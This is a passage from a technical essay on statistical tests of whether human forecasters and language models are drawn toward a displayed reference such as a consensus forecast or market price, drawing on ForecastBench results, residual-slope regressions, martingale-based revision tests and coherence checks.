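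Another difference is that Campbell and Sharpe studied the consensus, while Broughton and Lobo studied individual forecasts. *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues) finds that individual forecasters typically overreact to their own news, while the consensus underreacts to the average forecaster's news.

A consensus forecast can look anchored even when every forecaster overreacts. Suppose an index has risen by 6 points, and each forecaster has a noisy private signal of the rise. If the noise justifies moving only half as far as the signal suggests, honest forecasters will move by 3 points on average. Averaging cancels the noise, so the consensus should have moved by the full 6 points, and it looks anchored. If every forecaster instead overreacts by moving 60% of the way, the consensus still rises by only 3.6 points. Averaging the answers of several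 language models with different information could likewise produce attraction that none of the models shows individually.

Hess and Orbe (2011), in *Irrationality or Efficiency of Macroeconomic Survey Forecasts?*, reject the finding of anchoring. They repeated Campbell and Sharpe's analysis for 23 economic series and corrected later forecasts for the estimated bias, using only data available at the time. The corrections significantly improved accuracy for two series and worsened it for two others. Hess and Orbe conclude that the slope is a statistical artefact. They argue that analysts use much more information than the past values of a series, and that this extra information accounts for more than half of the slope in most of the series that seemed biased.

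The argument about extra information is less convincing than the failed corrections, which suggest that the bias was too small or too unstable to exploit. An analyst who made full use of the extra information would have errors unrelated to f − r, because f − r was already known. In Hess and Orbe's formula, the extra information generally contributes to a positive slope when the outcome responds to it more strongly than the forecast does. That would mean analysts adjusted too little, as Campbell and Sharpe claimed.

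### Running the test on a language model

No published study appears to have calculated S for a language model. The closest work uses other measures. *Fin-Bias* (2026) defines herding as agreement between a model's investment rating and an analyst's. When the analyst's report included the rating, many models' average agreement was above 90%. But GPT-5, GPT-4 and Claude models still averaged between the mid-80s and low 90s when the researchers removed the rating. Most of these models' agreement therefore didn't depend on seeing the rating, and the agreement rates don't show whether the models were too close to the analysts.

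The earnings study discussed earlier, *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals*, used all three numbers that the test requires. When the models were not told to stay near the consensus, 35.0% of their forecasts fell below the analysts' range and 23.9% fell above it. Knowing how many forecasts on each side of the consensus overshot or undershot the actual earnings would help show whether they were too close to the consensus or too far from it.

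A test on a language model could go as follows:

1. Collect numerical questions whose outcomes became known only after the model's training data ends. Yes-or-no questions won't work, because a sound estimate of 20% overshoots 80% of the time.
2. Put one reference value in each prompt and record exactly what the model saw. A consensus that someone updated after the model answered can't serve as the reference.
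3. Ask for the value that the outcome is equally likely to be above or below. Without this instruction, the model might report a mean or a most likely value.
4. Ask each question in a fresh conversation, and either use one answer per question or treat all the answers to a question as a single cluster.
5. Count the estimates on each side of the reference and the overshoots and undershoots among them. Report the two frequencies, S and the number of ties left out.
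6. Calculate the standard error by resampling whole events instead of individual answers. If ten questions depend on the same inflation release, they belong together.
7. Ask the same questions without the reference and calculate S for those answers too, still comparing them with the reference values that the model didn't see.

Any subgroups should depend only on facts known before the outcome. Broughton and Lobo also tested forecasts against the consensus, and found an S of 0.69 for months when the index changed little from the month before and 0.53 for months when it changed a lot. But an index that barely moved often ends up near the consensus. Forecasts far above the consensus will then almost always overshoot, and forecasts far below it will almost always undershoot, which raises S. Part of the difference may therefore come from how they divided the months.

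The reference contains information that the model didn't have when it gave the unprompted answers in the last step, so we shouldn't expect those answers to give an S of 0.5. In the weather example, they would give 0.85. If showing the service's forecast brought S down to 0.5, the model would be using the forecast about as well as it should. If S stayed at 0.85, the model would probably be ignoring the forecast, and if S fell to 0.42, the model would be relying on it too much.

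## Probabilities: checking calibration against the displayed number

The overshoot test doesn't work for yes-or-no events. A forecast of 0.7 overshoots whenever the answer is no, and if the forecast is well calibrated, that should happen 30% of the time, not 50%.

Averaging the two frequencies doesn't repair the test. Suppose a market price is 0.6 and a sound forecaster answers 0.7 on some questions and 0.5 on others. The answers of 0.7 overshoot 30% of the time and the answers of 0.5 undershoot 50% of the time, so S is 0.40, which looks like strong attraction. More generally, if the answers lie a distance d above or below the price, the best estimates lie d/k above or below it, and:

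S = ½ × [(1 − r − d/k) + (r − d/k)] = 0.5 − d/k

A sound forecaster (k = 1) therefore looks more attracted to the price the further it departs from it. Even a forecaster whose departures are twice as large as they should be gets an S of 0.45 when d is 0.1.

### Errors above and below the price

Calibration is a better starting point. A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. But even if a forecaster is calibrated overall, its estimates can still be drawn toward the displayed price.

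Suppose a model answers 40% on 200 questions. On 100 of them the displayed price was 36%, and the event happened 44 times. On the other 100 the price was 44%, and the event happened 36 times. The event happened 80 times in 200, so the model is perfectly calibrated. Yet on both sets of questions its answer was only half as far from the price as it should have been.

Averaging the error, y − f, separately for forecasts above and below the price reveals the problem. Here the average error is +4 points for forecasts above the price and −4 points for those below it. Attraction makes the average positive above the price and negative below it, and repulsion does the reverse. Half the difference between the two averages, here 4 points, serves the same purpose as S does for quantities. It also cancels the effect of any general tendency to guess low. If the model's probabilities were all 3 points lower,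 the averages would be +7 and −1, and half the difference would still be 4.

### The residual slope

These averages count a departure of 1 point the same as a departure of 20. The residual slope, which Campbell and Sharpe used for economic figures, also accounts for the size of the departure.

It works for yes-or-no events because p is the probability that y equals 1, so the difference between y and p is luck that neither the price nor the forecast could predict. The regression is:

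y − f = a + b(f − r) + luck

The slope, b, is again (1 − k)/k = 1/k − 1. The intercept, a, absorbs any general tendency to guess high or low.

A residual slope of 0.25 means that k is 1/1.25, or 0.8, so the model moves only 80% as far from the price as it should. If the price is 36% and the model answers 44%, it has moved 8 points when it should have moved 10, to 46%.

The slope can also reveal inconsistency that an average k hides. The model described earlier has a k of 3 on half its questions and −1 on the other half. If the proper departures are equally large in both halves, its residual slope is −0.8, which clearly shows that its departures are unreliable.

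Estimating the slope takes a lot of data, because a single yes-or-no outcome is mostly luck. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.3 and the model typically differs from the price by 8 percentage points, about 1,800 independent questions are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a slope of 0.25 at the 5% significance level. If the model typically differs by only 2 points, about 28,000 are needed. Random variation in the model's answers also makes the slope more negative, so a negative slope is weaker evidence of repulsion than a positive slope is of attraction.

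### Combining the forecast with the price

Rearranging the regression gives the best way to combine the forecast with the price:

y = a + (1 + b)f − br + luck

The weight on the forecast is 1/k, and the weight on the price is 1 − 1/k:

| Residual slope | k | Weight on forecast | Weight on price | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | −1 | departures half as large as they should be |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 1.25 | −0.25 | departures 80% as large as they should be |
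| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | correct use of the price |
| −0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | departures twice as large as they should be |
| −1 | no finite value | 0 | 1 | departures contain no useful information |

If a model saw the price and used it correctly, its estimate already reflects the information in the price, so the regression weight on the price should be zero. For estimates made without the price, the same regression gives w, the correct weight for the price. An analyst therefore can't interpret the weights without knowing whether the model saw the price.

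If the weights add up to 1 and there is no intercept, three averages are enough to calculate them. Two are Brier scores. A Brier score is the average squared difference between a probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Let A be the price's Brier score, B the forecast's, and D the average squared distance between the forecast and the price. Then:

weight on forecast = ½ + (A − B) / 2D

If the forecast and the price score equally well, the weight is ½ and k is 2. For example, if the price is 36% and the best estimate is 44%, a k of 2 gives a forecast of 52%, which is as far from 44% as the price is. Without other errors, any k between 0 and 2 gives a forecast that scores better than the price, so a better score doesn't show that a model used the price properly.

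Some analysts constrain both weights to between 0 and 1. This makes the weights easy to read as shares of information, but it prevents the analysis from detecting attraction, which requires a weight above 1 on the forecast. A model with a k of 0.8 would get a weight of exactly 1, the same as a model that made no error.

*AIA Forecaster* restricts its weights in this way. On 76 ForecastBench market questions, its forecasting system got a weight of 0.87, with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 1.00. The system's Brier score in this regression matches that of a run that included the price, so the weight suggests a k of about 1.15, or slight repulsion. But the interval ends at 1 only because the weights can't exceed 1, so the result can't exclude attraction.

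The system's final step also moves probabilities away from 50% by multiplying their log-odds by about 1.73. If the underlying models copied a price of 36%, the system would report 27%. The weight therefore describes the whole system, and the language models inside it may have used the price quite differently.

On the 1,610 liquid-market questions, the mixture gave the system only a third of the weight and had a Brier score of 0.106, compared with 0.111 for the price alone and 0.126 for the system alone. If the system had seen the prices, its weight would imply a k of 3, which is strong repulsion. If it hadn't, the other two-thirds is just the weight the price should get. The report doesn't make clear whether the system saw these prices, although it states that a separate test on live markets withheld them.

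The report's paired runs are easier to interpret. Showing the system the price improved its Brier score on ForecastBench market questions from 0.085 to 0.075, even though the price alone was less accurate than the system's own forecasts, scoring 0.096. This is good evidence that the system made some use of the price, but not that it gave the price the right weight.

### Market prices in ForecastBench

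ForecastBench is the best public source for studying what models do with a displayed price. Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *ForecastBench* as a continually updated test on future events. Each round has 500 yes-or-no questions, half of them from forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, records each market question's price when it assembles the round, usually ten days before forecasts are due. It gives this price to models on its Tournament leaderboard but withholds it on its Baseline leaderboard.

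The benchmark reports accuracy on the Brier Index:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

A perfect forecaster scores 100, and one that always answers 50% scores 50. The published index also adjusts for the difficulty of the questions.

In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that a forecaster who submitted the displayed price unchanged would have scored 70.93 on market questions as of 11 August 2026. ForecastBench runs its own models on the same questions with and without the price. The median run scored 51.5 without the price, hardly better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. Showing the price improved 29 of 30 runs.

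The price clearly influenced the models and made them much more accurate, though copying it would have made them more accurate still. Converted back to squared error, the medians imply that showing the price closed about 89% of the gap in error between the models' own estimates and the price.

That figure doesn't show how the models used the price. If their own estimates added no useful information to the price, a model could score 68.1 by moving about two-thirds of the way to the price on every question, or by copying the price exactly on 89% of questions and ignoring it on the other 11%.

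A steady model whose only fault was attraction would beat the price, so attraction alone can't explain a score of 68.1. Attraction combined with random error can. Each of these imaginary models departs from the price by about 18 points on average (the root mean square) and would score 68.1:

| Model | Proper distance from price | k | Random error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attracted and erratic | 13.0 points | 0.5 | 17.2 points |
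| Right on average but erratic | 9.2 points | 1 | 16.0 points |
| Repelled and steady | 4.6 points | 4 | none |

The attracted model should double its underlying departures, while the repelled model should reduce them to a quarter of their size. Neither the scores nor the typical distance from the price shows which model is which.

An experiment in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) shows how hard it is to diagnose a real system from its score. Murphy gave search agents the market price as an anchor for 200 ForecastBench questions. The price alone scored 81.5. A plain agent built on Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.9, and a version that kept a structured summary of its evidence and current probability scored 84.2.

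The summary also reduced the standard deviation between the agent's repeated attempts from 9.4 points to 3.0. But each final forecast was the average of five attempts, which had already removed most of the random variation, so this reduction probably explains less than a tenth of the fall in squared error. The rest could have come from better evidence, better use of the price or both. The improvement also depended on the model, since the summary didn't help GPT-5.4.

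### The entries that scored below the market

Dominus also tested 527 ForecastBench entries separately. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 scored significantly worse than the market and none scored significantly better.

ForecastBench compares forecasts with the market price on the day they were due, which is about ten days newer than the displayed price. So Dominus isn't quite right to describe these 442 entries as losing to the price they were given. On 3,175 resolved questions, the newer price had a Brier score of 0.0767 and the displayed price 0.0843. An entry that copied the displayed price exactly would therefore tend to lose to the newer one, and with enough questions it could be among the 442.

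A comparison with the displayed price is more relevant here. Of the 273 leaderboard entries, 204 scored no better than a forecaster that copies that price. Most of them would probably have done better by staying closer to it, but either repulsion or random error could have moved their estimates away. Outside teams don't publish their prompts, so nobody can be sure that their systems used the displayed price. Some may have looked up a newer one.

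Such comparisons also need scores from the same date, because the published index changes with the pool of questions. The score for copying the due-date price fell from 76.31 in April to 72.26 in August. The superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, made all their forecasts in July 2024, yet their score fell by 4.7 points over roughly the same period.

### Copy rates and correlations

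GPT-4.5 is the clearest case of apparent copying. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in October 2025 that the model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the displayed prices. The model gave the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its forecasts differed from the price by a median of half a percentage point.

Forecasts can correlate highly with the price without being close to it. If a model's forecasts were always halfway between the price and 50%, so that it forecast 70% when the price was 90% and 35% when the price was 20%, the correlation would be 1. The exact matches and the small median distance are better evidence that GPT-4.5 stayed near the price.

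The close match between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the displayed prices doesn't show attraction, because copying a price was an error only if GPT-4.5 had information that the price lacked. The few departures from the prices are too small to show whether there was attraction. If the prices had a standard deviation of 30 points, a correlation of 0.994 would leave typical departures of about 3 points. With 122 questions, the standard error of the residual slope would be about 0.8, so the data could hardly distinguish a k of 0.5 from a k of 2.

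Dominus counted a forecast as copied if it was within half a point of the market price, and found high copy rates among other leading entries. The rate was 67% for an anonymous entry called red-lizard and 58% for another called blue-turtle. These rates are hard to interpret for the same reason, and because half of the market questions have prices within 5 points of 0% or 100%, where independent forecasters often agree closely.

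### The dispute over what the scores mean

The Forecasting Research Institute wrote in October 2025 that copying the market price works because prediction markets are accurate, but is little evidence of a model's own ability. It considered the Baseline leaderboard, where models don't get the price, the better measure of progress on market questions. It also pointed out that copying a ten-day-old price is a poor strategy for any system that could look up the current one.

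In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. A system from Cassi AI was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. The institute cautioned that the human forecasts dated from 2024 and that the results were more consistent with parity than with AI being better.

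Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, thinks the scores are a poor measure of independent forecasting. In April 2026, its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* argued that other entrants had probably used the same shortcut as GPT-4.5, by fetching live prices when they submitted their forecasts. After the July announcement, its *Not So Fast* complained that the institute hadn't mentioned copying, and that nobody had examined whether the top systems were forecasting or just aggregating market prices.

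Good Judgment has a commercial interest in this question, but it's right that the ranking doesn't settle it. Still, copying alone can't explain Cassi's score, which was 5.67 points above the score for copying the displayed price and more than 4 points above the score for copying the newer one. Chance could also have helped, since Cassi's lead over the market was significant only without the correction for testing 527 entries. The superforecasters had access to prices too. According to Dominus, one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

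Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test in which an AI system only matched the market on Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions. The system's explanations mentioned relying on market-based trackers. Before the September 2025 cut, superforecasters put the probability of a cut at 100%, the market was in the low 90s, and the system was below 90% before it converged. This is weak evidence of attraction. If the best estimate was above the market price, the system started below the market when it should have been above it, and a single rate cut can't show whether the best estimate was 90% or 99%.

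### What the regressions on public data have found

*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) contains the calculation closest to a residual slope. Vaticinus, a company that develops forecasting systems, took about 371,000 model forecasts from 25 ForecastBench rounds, converted all probabilities to log-odds, and regressed the outcome on both the price and the forecast. It didn't restrict the weights, so a weight above 1 on a model's forecasts could have revealed attraction.

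The weights were too noisy to compare models. When the company split each round's questions in half and ranked the models by weight on each half, the two rankings had an average correlation of 0.22. Rankings by Brier score had a correlation of 0.87.

The forecasts' improvement over predictions made from the price alone was more stable. Adding a model's forecast to the price raised the log-likelihood, a measure of how well predictions fit the outcomes, by an average of about 0.001 per question. This gain is almost zero, and it didn't increase between 2024 and 2026.

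This measure doesn't depend on the size of the departures. If a model halved all its departures in log-odds, the regression would double the weight on its forecasts and recover the same information. The near-zero gain therefore counts against the idea that most models had valuable information but adjusted their forecasts too little in response to it. It can't rule out that a model had information its forecasts didn't reflect, because a forecast that copies the price exactly contains only the information in the price.

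Paired runs from July 2024 help with that problem. The gain was 0.0008 when models weren't shown the price and 0.0028 when they were, so the models of that time had little to add even when they couldn't copy it. Showing the price moved their estimates closer to it and improved their Brier scores in all 17 model families.

Showing the models the price also lowered the typical weight on their forecasts by 0.19. Vaticinus Research attributes this to the greater overlap between the forecasts and the price. But if the models had only moved part of the way to the price on every question, the weight should have risen, because smaller departures from the price would have carried the same information. The remaining departures may have become less reliable, but the weights are too noisy to establish this.

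Superforecasters did much better on the one round for which their forecasts are available, with a gain of about 0.09. The weight on their individual forecasts was 0.62 (interval 0.29 to 1.41). The superforecasters clearly had information that the price didn't reflect, but the interval is too wide to show whether they departed from the price too little or too much.

ForecastBench's public data would support a more direct test. The benchmark's own runs record which price was in the prompt, so an analyst could regress y − f on f − r with that price as r. If forecasts depart from the price by about 18 points, the standard error of the slope would be about 0.11 for 250 independent questions and 0.03 for 3,175. Running the same regression on the matched forecasts made without the price would show how much displaying the price changed the slope.

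Separating repulsion from random error takes two answers from the same model. ForecastBench has these for some models, because it has used more than one prompt on the same questions. If f₁ and f₂ are two such answers, both made with the price in view, then:

1/k = average of (y − r)(f₂ − r) / average of (f₁ − r)(f₂ − r)

If the random errors in the two answers are unrelated, they cancel out of this ratio. For the three imaginary models above, the ratio would be 2, 1 and 0.25, which correctly identifies attraction, proper use and repulsion, whereas the ordinary residual slope would be −0.75 for all three. Nobody appears to have published this calculation.

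### Telling a model how to use the price

*Forecasting Future Language* gives a more definite result, from an experiment on 856 markets. GPT-5.1 read recent news and the transcript of a company's previous earnings call, then estimated the probability that the company would mention a particular word on its next call. In some versions, the model also saw the market price from a week before that call. The prompt either included the price as one more piece of text or told the model to start from that price and revise it in light of the evidence, a method called market-conditioned prompting.

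| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Transcript and news, no price | 0.1991 |
| Price added as plain text | 0.1674 |
| Instruction to revise the price | 0.1470 |
| Price alone | 0.1402 |
| 70% price, 30% revised forecast | 0.1392 |

The instruction helped a lot, but the model would still have done better by copying the price. The scores for the price, the revised forecast and their mixture determine D and the best weight on the revised forecast. D is about 0.0145, so the model typically moved about 12 points from the price. The best weight is about 0.27, so k is about 3.8. The paper's text gives the price's score as 0.1441 instead of 0.1402 in one place, but even with that score k would be about 2.2.

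On average, GPT-5.1 moved much too far from the price even when the prompt told it to start there. Some of the excess could be random error rather than a consistent tendency to exaggerate the evidence. The mixture's advantage over the price is only 0.001, and the 856 markets come from 70 earnings calls, so that advantage could easily be chance. The evidence that the model should have stayed closer to the price is stronger than the evidence that its estimates added any information to the price.

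The revised forecasts were better calibrated than the market by the usual measure, which groups forecasts by their stated probability and compares each group with how often the events happened. Their average gap was 5.1 percentage points, compared with 6.5 for the market. But they had a worse Brier score than the market, so checking calibration while ignoring the price would not have revealed the problem.

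The paper suggests that the model is most useful when the market is unsure. The forecast and the price fell on opposite sides of 50% in 70 markets. When the price was between 50% and 70%, the revised forecast was closer to the outcome than the price was in 22 of 38 cases. At other prices, it was closer in only 6 of 32. However, a forecast on the other side of 50% must differ from a price of 85% by at least 35 points, but from a price of 52% by only 2. The comparison therefore includes much larger departures from confident prices, and the model may have done worse there because it had moved too far.

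### Forecasts that give a range of probabilities

When a forecaster gives probabilities for a range of outcomes, such as possible inflation rates, the displayed number may affect the width of the forecast as well as its centre. In *Herding in Probabilistic Forecasts* (2023), Jia, Keppo and Satopää analyse experts who want both to be accurate and to resemble other experts. They find that, under a wide range of conditions, these experts' forecasts are too close together and too wide.

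The residual slope can test whether the centre is too close to the reference. To test the width, an analyst can count how often the outcome falls inside the forecaster's 80% interval. If it does so 90% of the time, the intervals are too wide. A yes-or-no probability doesn't allow this second check, because a single number determines the whole forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute planned to add questions about quantiles to ForecastBench in fall 2026, which would let analysts check both the centre and the width of models' forecasts.

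## Tests that need no resolved outcomes

The overshoot and calibration tests compare estimates with what happened, but many questions take years to resolve and some never do. For example, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) includes 1,000 questions that resolve by 2028. A question about the effects of a policy that nobody adopted has no outcome. Randomly assigning the reference also avoids the need for outcomes, but it can't show how much weight a real market price deserves. Without outcomes, an analyst can still compare a model's estimate with its later estimates and its answers to related questions.

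### Why a good forecaster can't predict the direction of its next revision

Suppose a central bank will soon decide whether to cut its interest rate. The market price of a cut is 36%, but a speech that traders haven't yet noticed raises the best estimate to 44%. Tomorrow's jobs report is equally likely to be weak, which would raise the best estimate to 64%, or strong, which would lower it to 24%. The average of 64% and 24% is 44%, today's best estimate.

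Today's best estimate must equal the average of tomorrow's possible best estimates. Statisticians call this the martingale property. If a weak report had a 70% chance, tomorrow's best estimate would average 52%, and a forecaster who knew this would have no reason to say 44% today. The forecaster can know that the estimate will move by 20 points without knowing the direction.

### Turning the property into a test for a displayed number

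Now suppose the price pulls the model's first estimate to 40%. If the model weighs everything properly after reading the jobs report, it will answer 64% or 24%, so its average revision is +4 points, away from the price. If the best estimate after the speech had been below the price, the average revision would be downward, again away from the price.

Over many questions, an analyst can look for this pattern with a regression:

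f₂ − f₁ = a + b(f₁ − r) + news

Here f₁ is the first estimate made with the reference in view, and f₂ is the estimate after the new evidence. If f₂ is right on average, the slope b equals the residual slope, (1 − k)/k, so a positive b again suggests attraction and a negative b suggests repulsion. In the example, k is 0.5, so the slope is 1.

The test can need far fewer questions than one based on outcomes, because a revision usually varies less than a yes-or-no result. Detecting a residual slope of 0.25 took about 1,800 questions when the model typically differed from the price by 8 points. If the news typically moves estimates by 8 points, detecting the same slope in revisions takes about 125 questions.

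The experimenter must choose the new evidence without regard to whether it would raise or lower the estimate. The next scheduled jobs report would be suitable, but not an article found by searching for reasons the market is wrong, because that article would move even a perfect forecaster away from the price.

The model must also use the evidence, which is not guaranteed. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) gave small DeepSeek R1 models either the latest news update or the whole sequence of updates, and the full sequence did not consistently improve their forecasts. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) found that reordering the same pieces of evidence could change a model's stated probability, so it makes sense to vary where the new evidence appears in the prompt. Simple overreaction does less harm, because a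 model that moves to 74% or 14% instead of 64% or 24% still averages 44%.

### Why a lasting pull escapes the test

The slope depends on k at both times. If k₁ applies to the first estimate and k₂ to the second, the slope is k₂/k₁ − 1. These are four possibilities for the interest-rate question:

| k₁ | k₂ | First estimate | After weak report | After strong report | Average revision | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
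| 1 | 1 | 44% | 64% | 24% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 40% | 64% | 24% | +4 points | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 40% | 50% | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 44% | 78% | 18% | +4 points | 0.5 |

In the third row, the price pulls both estimates equally, and the revisions look perfectly rational. In the last row, the first estimate is correct and the second is repelled, but the slope is still positive. So a positive slope shows only that the later estimates were farther from the reference than the first ones. Interpreting it as early attraction requires assuming that the later estimates are sound.

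That assumption is hard to satisfy. If the price stays in the second prompt, its pull may persist, but removing it also removes whatever information it contained, which may make the second estimate worse.

One large move away from the reference also doesn't prove an error, because evidence can properly reduce trust in a source. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) points out that Bayes' rule doesn't determine how to treat a stated probability without an assumption about how reliable its source is. Suppose an observer is told that a coin lands heads 70% of the time, gives this statement an 80% chance of being right, and otherwise considers every rate equally likely. The observer then predicts heads with a probability of 66%. If the next ten flips produce only three heads, the chance that the statement is right falls to 28% and the prediction falls to 44%. The prediction has correctly moved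 22 points away from the stated number.

### The Martingale Score

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, used the martingale property to study how language models reason. A judge model, GPT-4o, read each model's reasoning and scored the belief expressed at each step from 0 to 1. He and colleagues then regressed the change in belief on the earlier belief and called the slope the Martingale Score. A score of 0.1 means that a model starting at 80% revises upward by 6 points more, on average, than one starting at 20%. They call a positive score belief entrenchment because the reasoning tends to strengthen the model's initial view.

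They tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, all now old. The questions came from forecasting sites, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and acceptance decisions at a machine-learning conference. They tested each model with no system prompt, with a prompt encouraging critical thinking, and with a prompt with instructions to favour its initial belief.

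When models reasoned step by step, the score was positive in 51 of 54 set-ups. It averaged 0.037 per step for forecasting, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for the Reddit questions. Oddly, the three negative scores all came from paper decisions under the prompt meant to cause entrenchment. When two copies of a model debated the forecasting questions, no score differed significantly from zero.

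On forecasting questions, set-ups with Martingale Scores further from zero had worse Brier scores. At a Martingale Score of zero, the fitted Brier score was slightly better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always answering 50%, and at 0.04 it was worse. He and colleagues acknowledge that they did not demonstrate this relationship for paper decisions, and suggest that acceptance decisions are too noisy a standard.

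The Martingale Score measures entrenchment in the model's own initial view, with no external number involved. It can't simply stand in for a test of attraction, and entrenchment can even imitate attraction. If a model's estimates drift from 70% to 75% and from 30% to 25%, they move away from any price near 50%, whether or not the model ever saw that price. Adding the first estimate to the regression as a separate variable helps to tell the two apart:

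f₂ − f₁ = a + b(f₁ − r) + c·f₁ + news

Entrenchment then mainly affects c, and the reference mainly affects b, provided that prices vary enough between questions. The revisions that He and colleagues studied came from the models' own reasoning, so an experimenter would also have to add new evidence. Random error in the first estimate also lowers the slope. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) correct for this in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*.

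### Estimates that drift without new evidence

A model's own output contains no new information about the world, so reading it should not change the model's estimates on average. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, illustrate this with a drug trial that has results for 50 of its 100 patients. A language model generates the other 50 results one at a time, each based on all the results before it. Its average prediction for the last patient should match its prediction for the 51st, because the only real data are still the first 50 results. In experiments on simple synthetic data, Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 violated this condition in some settings. Predictions sometimes drifted over long sequences even when they met the condition over short ones.

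In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for the same drift in ordinary multiple-choice questions. They told two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B, to answer each question many times in a row with their previous answers in view. Llama's probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. Appending a few independently sampled answers from the same model to the prompt reduced the drift, and so did training the models to make their early predictions match their later ones.

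The early drift lowered Llama's accuracy on a set of commonsense questions from 78% when it was asked once to 50% when it answered repeatedly without the sampled answers. With five sampled answers, its accuracy returned to 78%.

Kim and colleagues found that reducing the drift did not always improve calibration, so a settled estimate can still be wrong. They suggest that the probabilities settle because the model conditions on its own recent answers, which could itself keep pulling later estimates toward those answers. In a revision test, it is therefore safer to ask for f₂ in a fresh conversation that doesn't contain f₁.

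### Comparing movement with the fall in uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, derive another test from the martingale property. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in a probability f, and uncertainty as f(1 − f), which is highest at 50%. The average movement equals the average fall in uncertainty for a forecaster who updates correctly.

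Their example is the probability that two fair coins both land heads, which starts at 25%. If the first coin lands tails, the probability falls to 0 and stays there, so the movement is 0.25², or 0.0625. If it lands heads, the probability rises to 50% and then moves to either 100% or 0, so the movement is 0.0625 + 0.25, or 0.3125. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 0.1875. The initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, which is also 0.1875, and it falls to 0 by the end.

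The equality also holds before a question resolves. In the interest-rate example, movement is 0.04 whether the estimate goes from 44% to 64% or to 24%, and uncertainty falls by an average of 0.04. If attraction lowers the first estimate to 40% and then disappears, the average movement of 0.0416 exceeds the average fall in uncertainty of 0.0336.

Attraction can also produce too little movement. If the price is 60%, the best estimate is 70% and the model's first estimate is 65%, the later revision tends to move away from 50%, and movement falls short of the reduction in uncertainty by 0.015. The result depends on where the price and the best estimate lie relative to 50%, so it can't identify attraction to the price. As Augenblick and Rabin explain, their statistic detects a tendency to return to 50%, and an analyst can replace 50% with another fixed point. Using the displayed number as that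 point gives the earlier regression of revisions on f₁ − r.

The movement test is more useful as a general check on a forecaster or on the source of a reference. In a dataset of more than 3,000 people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events, movement exceeded the fall in uncertainty by 20% on average. On a large sports-betting market, the two were nearly equal after Augenblick and Rabin removed very rapid price changes. The test doesn't carry over directly to quantities such as inflation, because you can't tell from a series of forecasts how uncertain the forecaster was, but the regression of revisions works for both probabilities and quantities.

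### Comparing answers to related questions

A model's probabilities for "Will the bank cut its rate?" and "Will the bank not cut its rate?" should add up to 100%. Suppose it answers 50% to each in separate conversations. If the experimenter adds "My phone battery is at 30%" to the first prompt only and that answer falls to 47%, the total is 97%, and the missing 3 points show the number's influence. If the experimenter added a market price instead, the total could reasonably differ from 100%, since the model would have more information for one question than for the other.

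The two answers often fail to total 100% even when neither prompt contains a number. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tested a forecaster that combined GPT-5.1 with news searches. For opposite questions, the average squared violation was 0.047, which means the total typically missed 100% by about 22 points. An experimenter therefore needs to know the total without a displayed number. Subtracting it from the total with one cancels the answer to the second question and leaves f − m for the first, which is the ordinary measure of influence. Adding a number to only one question is thus mainly useful when m isn't available.

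Adding the same irrelevant number to both questions reveals more. If the number pulls both answers by the same fraction, then:

total − 1 = (1 − k)(2r − 1)

With r at 70% and k at 0.9, the total is 104%, and an analyst can calculate k from that total without knowing p or m. Repeating the test with r at 30% should give 96%, and comparing the two totals removes the effect of any general tendency to say yes. With four mutually exclusive outcomes that cover every possibility, the same pull toward 70% would raise the total to 118%.

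Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, ran an experiment close to this one. They showed models 60 days of a stock's returns and asked, in separate conversations, for the probabilities of 14 related events, such as the next day's return falling within a certain range. They measured incoherence by the profit a bettor could guarantee by trading at those probabilities. For example, if a model gives 60% to both an event and its opposite, a bettor who sells half a contract on each collects 0.60 and pays out 0.50 whatever happens. The guaranteed profit of 0.10 is also the smallest amount by which both probabilities could be lowered to make them coherent.

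Without any added note, the average profit ranged from 0.002 for gpt-oss-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Andrews and Sarkar then added one of seven irrelevant notes to gpt-oss-120B's prompts. Most of the notes made its answers significantly less coherent, some by about a factor of ten. Two of the largest effects came from a note reporting a gut feeling that "the probability is around 70%" and a note about feeling optimistic. A note about a phone battery at 70% also had a significant effect, but so did one about having had coffee, which contains no number.

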